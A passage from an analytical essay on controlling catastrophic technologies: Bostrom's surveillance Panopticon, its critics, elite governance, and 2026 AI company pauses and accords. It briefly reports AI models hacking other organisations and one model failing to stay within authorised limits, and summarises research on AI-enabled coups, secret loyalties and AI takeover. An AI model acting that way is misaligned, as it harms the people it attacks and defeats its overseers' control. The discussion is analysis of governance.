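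Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer a general slowdown but would lose out by slowing down alone. If a company about four months ahead of the best open-weight models stopped for six months while everyone else continued, anyone could download a better model than the one it was selling. Individual companies have paused some work for a few weeks, but a longer pause needs their competitors to join in.

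*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the full text of the statement. Early signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of those at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, though many of them were senior. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Nate Soares of MIRI thought it too mild. He objected that security measures and oversight, two of the things the signatories wanted time for, would be useless against machines that were rapidly improving themselves.

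Dean Ball, a signatory who works at OpenAI, suggests that an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. Most of the leading developers are in those two countries, so the agreement would cover much of the frontier even with only two members. It would also have to settle what happens to open-weight models. Chinese companies publish the best of these, and The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models so far does not cover open-weight models. If the two governments slowed the frontier but companies kept publishing weights, open-weight models would catch up, and defenders would lose the period in which they have better tools than attackers.

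## What complete enforcement would require

Nuclear, chemical and AI controls have all been breached, and the world has survived because no single breach did unlimited damage. With a technology like Bostrom's "easy nukes", anyone who evaded the controls could destroy a city, and with a worse technology one person could destroy everything. Enforcement would then have to be nearly perfect, and stay that way until protection was available.

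### Why ordinary countermeasures fall short

Before he turns to surveillance, Bostrom considers more familiar measures such as secrecy, which he thinks can buy time at best, because somebody else will eventually make the same discovery. Scientists also have trouble keeping secrets. If one journal refuses a paper, its author can send it to a laxer journal or post it online. When researchers argued in public about withholding some bird flu results, they drew more attention to those results. Bostrom admits that successful suppression might leave no public record, so the known cases may make secrecy look less effective than it is.

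Restricting materials cannot stop someone from making a weapon out of ordinary goods. Deterrence works only on people who mind being caught, and the apocalyptic residual would act anyway. If one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe, even guaranteed punishment would not prevent it.

Caution helps mainly against hidden risks, and only if less careful people do not go ahead with what the careful ones avoid. A state that refrains from a first strike does not remove its rival's reason to strike. Risk assessment lowers the risk only if it leads someone to take another measure, and it can increase the risk by drawing attention to a dangerous idea.

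Bostrom's estimate suggests that changing what people want does little to prevent easy mass destruction: halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He treats it as roughly equally likely that one user could kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The logarithmic calculation used for access restrictions then gives a reduction of 10 per cent if the number of users needed could span three orders of magnitude, and 5 per cent if it could span six.

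To see why the figure is so low, suppose 8,000 people want to destroy civilization and each could kill a million. Devastation in Bostrom's sense means about 1.2 billion deaths, so 1,200 of these people would be enough to cause it. Persuading half of the 8,000 to give up would still leave 4,000, more than three times the number needed.

Bostrom is more hopeful about changing the motives of states, because there are few of them. A technology that rewarded striking first would be much less alarming if the rival states were as friendly as Finland and Sweden are.

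### Preventive policing and global governance

The two remaining conditions on Bostrom's list are effective global governance and preventive policing good enough to stop a prohibited act before it happens. The semi-anarchic default condition lacks both.

Policing can address the threat from an individual who wants to cause mass destruction, but it does little about rival states with an incentive to attack each other, because those states control the police. Bostrom notes that strong domestic control may have made past wars bloodier, since it helped governments to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A global authority could deal with rival states by ordering them to dismantle their weapons and sending inspectors, or by keeping its own arsenal in case a state cheated. It could also make every country do its share against a much worse form of global warming. That would not require watching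 individuals closely, since dangerous emissions take years to build up and governments can penalise polluters afterwards.

Some threats would require both preventive policing within countries and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country without adequate policing would endanger all the others, even if it was otherwise well governed. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. On his argument, other countries could not accept its refusal to conduct surveillance, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy.

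This requirement is far stronger than any in an existing treaty. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its inspectors, failed to stop Syria from using chemical weapons. Bostrom points out that one superpower could meet the requirement if it were dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. That possibility makes the question of who would control the system even more important.

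### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive preventive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view or send an inspector, a drone or armed police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Both software and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the other ways such a system could be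 used.

He says that if the system cost about $140 a year for each person, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8 billion people the bill is $1.12 trillion, so the claim holds if world output exceeds $112 trillion. The answer depends on the year and on how one measures output:

| Year and measure | World output (approximate) | Cost at $140 a person |
|---|---|---|
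| 2019, market exchange rates | $88 trillion | 1.2 per cent |
| 2019, purchasing power | $135 trillion | 0.8 per cent |
| 2025, market exchange rates | $117 trillion | just under 1 per cent |
| 2025, purchasing power | $207 trillion | 0.5 per cent |

Purchasing-power figures adjust for lower prices in poorer countries. They suit the officers' wages, which would be set locally, but market exchange rates suit the cameras and chips, which cost about the same everywhere. At market rates, the claim was slightly wrong when Bostrom published it and is now barely correct.

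The $140 is an assumption, since Bostrom says only what would follow if the price fell that far. Staff alone could use up a good part of it. Reviewing one minute of recording per person per day would take about 17 million eight-hour shifts a day, or around 26 million officers, allowing for weekends and holidays. At $10,000 a year each, their wages would come to about $33 for every person monitored. The network is another obstacle, because roughly 2 billion people do not use the internet. And in a country that produces $700 per person a year, $140 per person is a fifth of its output, so richer countries would have to pay.

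Bostrom thinks the system might still save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. That assumes the system works as intended, which is much harder to achieve than making it affordable.

### False alarms and missed plotters

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. At one in a million, a population of 8 billion would include 8,000 such people. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it would produce about 8 million false alarms and at most 8,000 true ones, so about 999 of every 1,000 people flagged would be innocent.

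Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to the people wrongly flagged. A polite question through the tag would be a nuisance, but prison would be a disaster. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require the system to be ten times as accurate, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent and every plotter caught.

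The 0.1 per cent error rate in this example is also optimistic, because it assumes the software judges each person only once. If it judged everyone daily with the same error rate, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 31 per cent of humanity at least once in a year. Limiting false flags to 8 million a year would require an error rate of about one in 365,000 per person per day.

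Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms. If they cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people and wrongly cleared 1 per cent of the plotters, about 80,000 innocent people and 7,920 plotters would remain under suspicion. That would be a remarkable result for ordinary police work, but it would fall short of complete enforcement because the reviewers would have let 80 plotters go.

Missed plotters are the harder problem when one success is fatal. If the system has an independent 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each of the 8,000 plotters, there is still a 55 per cent chance that at least one gets through. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, it could miss no more than about one in 76,000. No existing system for detecting human intentions comes near this accuracy. The calculation assumes that everyone who escapes notice succeeds. Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest that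 many would not, although a technology easy enough to use to justify the Panopticon would leave them fewer ways to fail.

Making the software more sensitive would catch more plotters but also accuse more innocent people. Bostrom mentions narrower versions that would accuse fewer. Tags might be required only for people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern", or people under weak suspicion might only lose access to certain equipment. Another version would send an anonymised recording to 100 random citizens and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten thought it needed investigation. But a list would miss anyone who had given no earlier sign of danger, so these versions suit threats that society could survive even if a few plotters got through.

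### Building the system before it is needed

Bostrom doubts that a government that waited until it saw a specific danger would have time to build a surveillance system of this kind. The system would take many years to construct and make reliable, whereas a blogger might explain tomorrow how to misuse a laboratory's latest result. Bostrom is equally sceptical about improvising global cooperation. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament.

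He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He calls the danger of this "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that officials switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but the cameras would still be there when somebody less scrupulous took over.

Bostrom's partial answer is "structured transparency", a design in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information they need. He thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to this, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. Agreement on such limits is already hard to reach. Nazzaro (2026) reports in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* that Anthropic lost a US government contract in a dispute over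 how far officials could use its AI to monitor people in the United States.

He also argues that starting a careful project in calm times might make totalitarianism less likely, by preventing a cruder one during a crisis. That is possible, but the careful project would also give a government in a later crisis a finished system.

Bostrom himself lists many drawbacks. Better social control could help despots survive rebellions, and an intolerant majority could use it against people with unusual beliefs or ways of life. People who know that everything they do is recorded may become bland and cautious. A world government would be a single point of failure, with no rival state left to show that another way of living works better. Bostrom does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. He claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis adds a reason for stronger policing and global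 governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability.

### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a November 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom had said almost nothing about the drawbacks of more governance because he considered them well known. Hanson argued that anyone who looks for new advantages of governance should look just as hard for new disadvantages.

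Hanson also doubts the trend that makes the hypothesis feel urgent, which is that individuals can do more and more damage with guns, germs, poisons or computers. Many people claim this, but he had not seen a data series that showed it for any of them. He quotes Sandberg, who plotted an index of how many people a weapon could theoretically kill. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. However, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon could theoretically kill about the same number of people per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small groups can do.

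This is good evidence against the idea that the world is moving steadily towards "easy nukes". It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, because one exceptional invention would be enough to make it true. For example, nobody could have predicted nuclear fission from a chart of weapons up to 1932.

Hanson's warning that "bad cases make bad law", a maxim lawyers use against basing general rules on extreme examples, is harder to answer. He points out that unlikely catastrophes can be used to argue for less governance as well as more, and that nobody has a good way to weigh the two arguments against each other. He would prioritise making governments better at governing, so that people could have more of the benefits without the drawbacks.

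### Liberty and faster progress

Maxwell Tabarrok goes further in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), an essay on the EA Forum, arguing that political liberty and rapid, open progress may lower existential risk even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He says most dangerous technologies probably have several antidotes. For example, good vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could each replace surveillance as a defence against an engineered pathogen. With more inventors at work, an antidote is more likely to appear before the danger or alongside it.

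The last step is correct in his version of the urn, but the effect can be small. Suppose the urn holds 100 inventions, including one dangerous invention and its antidote, and people draw them in random order. If they draw one at a time, the antidote has a 50 per cent chance of coming before the dangerous invention. If they draw ten at a time, the chance that it comes before or in the same handful is only 54.5 per cent. A better argument for speed is that it shortens the wait for an antidote, but people have to survive that wait, and they might not if anyone could use the dangerous invention at once. Tabarrok's confidence that antidotes exist also rests mostly on the power of technology in general, which is weak evidence that any particular weapon has one.

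Tabarrok's criticism of a global surveillance state is more persuasive. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the problem of rival states trivial, because the authority could simply forbid the destructive act. Tabarrok replies that an authority able to solve a problem may not want to. Governments could stop subsidising fossil fuels, for example, but many do not. A world government would also have reasons to crush dissent and to hold back inventions that might create rival centres of power. It would need a powerful AI to watch everyone and perhaps a nuclear arsenal to keep control, and these are two of the technologies people most want to restrain.

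A commenter on Tabarrok's essay objected that it presents Bostrom as recommending policies he only analyses. The objection is fair, because Bostrom supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as destroying a city. But the tags would record everything else too, and Tabarrok's argument about incentives applies to whoever holds the recordings.

### When strict control adds to the danger

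The essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* applies a similar argument to AI. Its author, who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips, argues that the danger of a slowdown depends on how it is done, though its supporters often present the choice as one between a large risk of extinction and a harmless delay. Whoever controlled the world's computing power could make their own rule permanent, especially when democracy is already weakening. The result might be worse than extinction if it included vast suffering.

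Supporters of such controls often compare AI chips with uranium. The essay rejects the comparison because uranium has only two main uses in large quantities, bombs and electricity, so governments can guard it without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. Chips have many legitimate uses, so strict control means looking into what people do with them. The author spent months searching for a technical method that would catch only the dangerous uses and concluded that there probably isn't one.

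If controls lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 4 per cent but brought a separate 5 per cent risk of permanent tyranny, the combined risk would fall only from 10 to 8.8 per cent. Above a 6.25 per cent risk of tyranny, the controls would do more harm than good, even if tyranny were no worse than extinction. The essay accepts some export controls and checks on customers, which carry much less risk of tyranny. MIRI's draft treaty, which would require supervision of large computing clusters but not ordinary computers, falls between these measures and complete enforcement.

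Ćirković adds that oppression may create the people the system is meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and years later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance radicalises more people, whose existence then justifies more surveillance. He recommends research on how totalitarianism radicalises people and how to reverse it.

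A novel is weak evidence, though Ćirković also cites scholars who describe the nihilism of totalitarian movements. The novel itself contains a counterexample, since Ye's chief ally is an American billionaire who joined the cause out of radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo, a real group, also recruited its members in a democracy.

If the effect is real, it matters most in a world that is already very strictly policed. By Bostrom's reasoning, doubling the residual in an unpoliced world would usually change little, since there would probably be enough destroyers already. But if surveillance has a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each plotter, an increase from 8,000 plotters to 16,000 raises the chance that at least one gets through from 55 to 80 per cent. The failure rate of the surveillance would have to halve to keep that chance at 55 per cent. Ćirković nevertheless concedes in a note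 that something like the Panopticon could prove necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

### Huemer's case for an intrusive state

The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) makes the opposing case in *The Case for Tyranny*, presenting it as an argument against liberty that he finds hard to answer. He argues for "a pretty intrusive state", but not for concentration camps or bans on criticising the government, and admits that he chose the title to attract clicks.

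Huemer expects technology to keep getting more powerful and cheaper while remaining as easy to misuse. He thinks a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything, and that someone among 8 billion people will want to. He considers controls on particular technologies, but doubts that anyone can foresee every method of destruction. He also has little faith in defences, because destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. The remaining option he sees is constant monitoring of everyone, including government officials, and he ends by asking readers for a better solution.

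Several of them replied that states have killed far more people than individuals have. Huemer agrees that governments create existential risks, but he compares governments and individuals with the same weapon. He is almost certain that humanity would be gone within a year if every individual could destroy it. If only the largest governments could, humanity might last many orders of magnitude longer, because almost everyone wants to survive and a large group is unlikely to choose extinction.

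This is a strong argument against letting everyone have such a weapon. It is less convincing as an argument for the intrusive state, because a government can want humanity to survive and still oppress it forever. One reader, Yujiri, pointed out that a tyranny that halved the quality of every future life would destroy half of the future's value. Even if such a tyranny guaranteed survival, liberty would be the better choice as long as it gave humanity more than an even chance of surviving. On Huemer's assumptions liberty gives humanity almost no chance, so the disagreement depends on whether technology will really give everyone the means to cause extinction.

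Nobody knows that yet. Bostrom's practical advice is much milder than the measures in his thought experiment. He suggests starting with the fields where a catastrophic invention seems most likely, for example by tracking key materials in biotechnology and protecting whistleblowers. He warns that such measures would cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

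## Whether elites can be relied on to run the scheme

Premise 6 is that those who run the scheme will use it as intended. Someone has to decide which technologies are dangerous, hold the ones that nobody else may have, and read the intelligence about who is trying to get them. Few people can do this work, so most versions of the strategy lead to elite-led governance, in which a small group of officials, scientists, executives or funders controls a technology and the public has little say.

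*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) uses the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite: a group with decision-making powers whose members would be unlikely to turn up in a random draw from the population. Elected politicians usually fit this definition, so democracies rely on elites too. Democracies differ in that people outside the elite can remove its members.

| Group | Motives besides safety | Knows most about | Who can remove its members | Usual time in charge |
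|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians and officials | Re-election, national advantage | Law and intelligence | Voters, legislatures and courts, in a democracy | A few years in a democracy, decades in some dictatorships |
| Scientists | Discovery, reputation | The technology | Employers and funders | A career |
| Executives | Profit, market share | The technology and its users | Directors and shareholders, unless a founder controls the votes | As long as the company does well |
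| Philanthropists | Their own idea of what does most good | Whatever their advisers know | Almost nobody | A lifetime, or longer through a foundation |

The groups overlap, and they are less able to check each other when one person belongs to several of them. Elon Musk runs xAI and gave the $10 million with which the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, began its work. Cremer and Kemp also list him as an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

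Whether to rely on a group depends on its motives, its competence, its accountability and how long its control would last. Accountability can make up for bad motives or poor judgement, because voters or courts can remove an official who turns out to be corrupt or foolish, but it can't help if the first mistake is fatal.

### The case for a small group

Some of the work needs experts. A random group of citizens could not have worked out that a mirror bacterium might escape the immune system. A small group can also discuss a danger such as Bostrom's "easy nukes" in private, whereas a parliamentary debate would make the weapon public knowledge.

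Small groups can act quickly. Bostrom (2019) imagines cases in which a government has only hours or days to respond after learning of a vulnerability. In June 2026, American officials got Anthropic's most capable models withdrawn within days, faster than any legislature would have passed a law. Agreement is also easier with fewer parties, because there are fewer pairs that might have a dispute to settle. Six companies form 15 pairs, while 190 countries form 17,955.

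The members of an elite also want to stay alive. Huemer relied on this when he argued that humanity would last far longer if only the largest governments could destroy it. The fact that no leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 offers some support. But 81 years is too short a record to rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, a yearly chance of nuclear attack of up to 3.6 per cent, which would mean a 67 per cent chance of at least one attack over a 30-year protection gap.

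A leader who wants to live may still take existential risks. On the assumptions of Bostrom's 2026 paper, a leader with 20 years left would live longer on average by launching superintelligence at once, even if it had a 98 per cent chance of killing everyone. Few people would accept those odds, but an ageing leader could take a much smaller risk out of self-interest, exposing everyone else to it without their consent.

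### Whose interests the scheme would serve

Cremer and Kemp's main objection is that the people who would run the scheme often create the danger themselves. They call military-industrial complexes, enormous technology firms and powerful states "Agents of Doom", and point out that these organisations also control the surveillance.

Past cases support them. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for looking after the Biological Weapons Convention, committed the largest known breach of it. The AI models that attacked Hugging Face were still inside OpenAI. A scheme that monitored only citizens and customers would have missed both.

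Bostrom's limits on preventive policing would not solve this problem. He says it should suppress only acts condemned by nearly everyone and by a similar majority of domestic interests, weighted by their power. This requirement makes the system easier to set up, because hardly anyone powerful would oppose it. But the system would not cover any dangerous activity that powerful people favour, which at present includes building superintelligence.

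Funders have interests of their own. In December 2021, Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy funding for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and more than $37 million for other global catastrophic risks. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's dominant outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach, closely resembles ideas popular in Silicon Valley. The approach combines transhumanism, which values exploring forms of life beyond the human, with total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being, and the view that concern for the far future should often determine what people do now.

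This outlook affects what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress, just as it would if a nuclear war killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find this strange. They cite a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of whom were men.

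People with these values might run the scheme honestly and still make choices that most of humanity would reject. In particular, they would be reluctant to give up a dangerous technology for good, even when that was the safest course. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field dismisses bans too quickly, and that nobody has explained why carefully slowing some technologies and speeding up others worldwide would be easier than banning the worst ones.

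Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. The field's funding also does not show that donors dictated its conclusions. When they wrote the first version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received money from Musk and Open Philanthropy, and Kemp worked at the Cambridge centre, which the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn had co-founded. Rich donors evidently did not prevent this criticism, though nobody knows how many criticisms researchers kept to themselves for fear of losing a grant.

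In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) discuss a proposal by Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, to treat humanity's survival as a security matter, much as governments treat national survival. They fear that a dominant country's interests could be mistaken for humanity's, and that the work would fall to a "global security elite" operating within the existing hierarchy of states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already somewhat resembles this arrangement, but it has probably also limited the number of nuclear powers, so a scheme that serves the interests of powerful countries can still lower the risk.

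Hobson and Corry also worry that emergency measures against risks have no natural end. A threat, such as an approaching army, has an identifiable cause and eventually passes, whereas a risk is a possibility of future harm, and there will always be some. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not estimate how likely abuse is.

Kemp looks for historical evidence in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), his book on the collapse of states and empires. According to Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* (2026), he finds that inequality was entrenched in these societies before they fell. In his account, wealth turned into political power, and rulers extracted so much that they weakened their societies from within. In an interview with Mongabay, *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025), he says that problems such as arms races would be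 quite easy to solve technically, and that the real obstacle is power.

A pattern among collapsed societies is weak evidence by itself, because many states that lasted for centuries were also very unequal. Kemp's remedies are still relevant to the strategy. ZME Science's *Self termination is most likely* reports that he wants to cap extreme wealth, break up monopolies and give citizens' assemblies a share of power. A cap on wealth would also help with premise 4, since fewer people could afford a dangerous technology.

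Bostrom's defenders reply that Cremer and Kemp misread him. *Democratising Risk* describes extreme policing and widespread surveillance as his "preferred solution", although he only analyses them as a response to a hypothesis he leaves open. In *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Sundaram (2023) also criticises the preference for control from above, but says explicitly that Bostrom does not call such a system desirable.

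Cremer and Kemp's case is that Bostrom published the paper in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. In a 2021 magazine article, he also told readers with influence over policing and global governance that fundamental changes in those areas "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation". Bostrom's defenders are right about what he wrote. But a ruler who wanted these powers could quote the recommendation without its conditions, so the danger Cremer and Kemp describe does not depend on what Bostrom meant.

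### What scientists have managed to control

The physicists who built the atomic bomb understood it better than anyone, and many of them wanted to restrain its use. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago led by James Franck urged the American government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it in the war. In July Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition to the president. The government bombed two cities in August. But the scientists had been divided. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and two colleagues had advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

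The scientists had more success just after the war, when they lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy. Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. But in October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and in 1954 the commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance.

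Sundaram's distinction between being "an authority" and being "in authority" applies here. Scientists may design a system of control, but officials with other aims can take it over, so the designers' good intentions are weak evidence of how others will use it ten years later.

Scientists kept some influence by less direct means. Bertrand Russell wanted a single world government with a monopoly on military force, but the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of the manifesto he wrote with Albert Einstein, became a loose network of national groups. They brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Russell also founded the Committee of 100, which encouraged civil disobedience against nuclear weapons.

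The Asilomar conference of 1975 is the usual example of scientists governing themselves successfully. In the early 1970s, researchers in California learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Nobody had been hurt, but Paul Berg of Stanford and his colleagues publicly asked scientists to put off some experiments until a conference could discuss the dangers. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. After three days at Asilomar, the attendees agreed to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to keep postponing the most dangerous work, such as experiments with DNA from pathogens. These recommendations became the basis for American regulation.

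Critics object to who attended and what they discussed. Sundaram counts some 150 molecular biologists, a handful of non-practising lawyers, and one bioethicist. A few journalists could attend, but an embargo limited what they could report. The organisers left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner says the participants treated the matter as a technical problem with a technical solution. They may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules from outside.

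The omission of biological warfare was serious, because the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its weapons programme in the same decade. The biologists at Asilomar were qualified to judge the danger of laboratory accidents and could influence colleagues who cared about their good opinion, but they had no way to restrain a government. They also gave up fairly little, since most of the work they postponed could resume under safer conditions.

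Amateurs as well as leading scientists can act responsibly. Sundaram has studied community laboratories, where amateurs do biology outside universities and companies. Many of these laboratories have adopted a code of ethics, and some interview applicants or require people to work in pairs or groups so that others can see what they are doing. These practices would make it harder to misuse a shared laboratory, though someone planning an attack could work at home.

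### Company promises and the White House Accord

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This makes sense for the company, because a less careful rival could overtake it during a pause. But developers are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the exception applies when a pledge would be most useful.

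Both leading American companies nevertheless paused some work that summer. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

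The pauses are evidence that executives sometimes put safety first, because a company loses sales when it shelves a product. However, they came after the companies' own models had broken into other organisations' computers. Executives who respond to an embarrassing incident might not respond to a danger that gives no warning. They also decide for themselves when a pause ends.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the agreement's four layers of oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process.

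The accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or standard testing method. None of its four layers lets anyone outside a company stop a release. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the signatories acknowledge that governments could later turn the measures into law. The vice president made clear on the day of the signing that the administration prefers, for now, to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

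Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence heads it and that the vice president and treasury secretary are members. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its stated purpose is to keep the United States the world leader in AI. Officials with that purpose have a reason to play down dangers that would justify slowing down.

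Illinois has gone further than the accord by requiring independent audits from 2028. A company can drop a voluntary promise by rewriting its policy, but it has to persuade legislators to change a law.

### How long their control would last

Control could end too soon or last too long. Kahn worried about the first. He doubted that even "some sort of disciplined absolutist power elite" could keep monopolising the knowledge behind a $10 doomsday machine, but he gives no reason in the passage Wellerstein quotes.

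One reason is that secrets leak. If 100 people know the secret and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance a year of revealing it, the chance of a leak within 30 years is 95 per cent. With ten people it is 26 per cent, but ten people can't police the world, and the officers who worked for them would have to know roughly what to look for. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years after Hiroshima, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs had been passing the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project.

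The opposite danger is that an elite keeps its powers after the need for them has passed, or uses them for something else. Even if the first leaders are trustworthy, their successors may not be. Suppose the leadership changes every six years and each new group has a 5 per cent chance of abusing the scheme. The chance that at least one group abuses it is about 23 per cent over a 30-year gap and 72 per cent over 150 years. A bad leadership may also use its powers to make sure that nobody ever replaces it.

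Cremer and Kemp give examples of emergencies that strengthened governments. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions support much of the country's surveillance. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the country to give its president sole authority to order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died when governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. The study gives no support to the idea that drastic powers save lives, though it does not prove that the powers caused the deaths, since badly run governments may both rely on emergency powers and handle disasters poorly.

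A world government might be harder to correct than a national one. Bostrom himself notes that it would be further from ordinary people, that some would see it as less legitimate, and that it might drift from the public interest.

Advanced AI could make a seizure of power much easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. In the paper's forum summary, they observe that even dictators now depend on other people, including soldiers and civil servants. Those people can refuse. Suppose a coup needs 20 officials, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 cooperate is about 1 per cent. If AI systems do the work of 15 of them, the chance that the remaining five all cooperate is about 33 per cent.

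The authors identify three dangers: AI systems could be loyal only to the head of an institution, they could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a shorter version, says that the likeliest plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. One reader of that version added that the plotters might lose control themselves, because they would have to trust their AI systems with the coup and could not easily use people to supervise them. A system with aims of its own would then have an opportunity to take over.

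Nobody has staged such a coup, and the argument depends on AI systems more capable than those that exist. But there is a conflict within the strategy, because restricting access to a few authorised people gives them the exclusive access that could make a coup possible. Davidson and colleagues recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing the best systems among several parties, and buying the AI for critical government work from more than one supplier.

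Sharing has its own dangers, since each additional holder might cause a catastrophe. Suppose each holder has an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so. Suppose also that each has a 20 per cent chance of being willing to impose a tyranny, which succeeds only if all the holders are willing, because any other holder would resist. The combined risk with *n* holders is 1 − 0.98ⁿ × (1 − 0.2ⁿ):

| Holders | Combined risk |
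|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6 per cent |
| 2 | 7.8 per cent |
| 3 | 6.6 per cent |
| 4 | 7.9 per cent |
| 10 | 18.3 per cent |

On these invented figures, three holders are safest. A single holder is worse than ten, even though ten are much more likely to cause an accident. If the holders would collude, the advantage of having several mostly disappears.

### Whether wider control works better

Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies to examine policies for reducing existential risk, and ordinary citizens to approve them. They argue that this is fairer, because everyone bears the risk, and that it leads to better decisions. They base the second claim partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group can solve problems more accurately than a less diverse group of individually better problem solvers.

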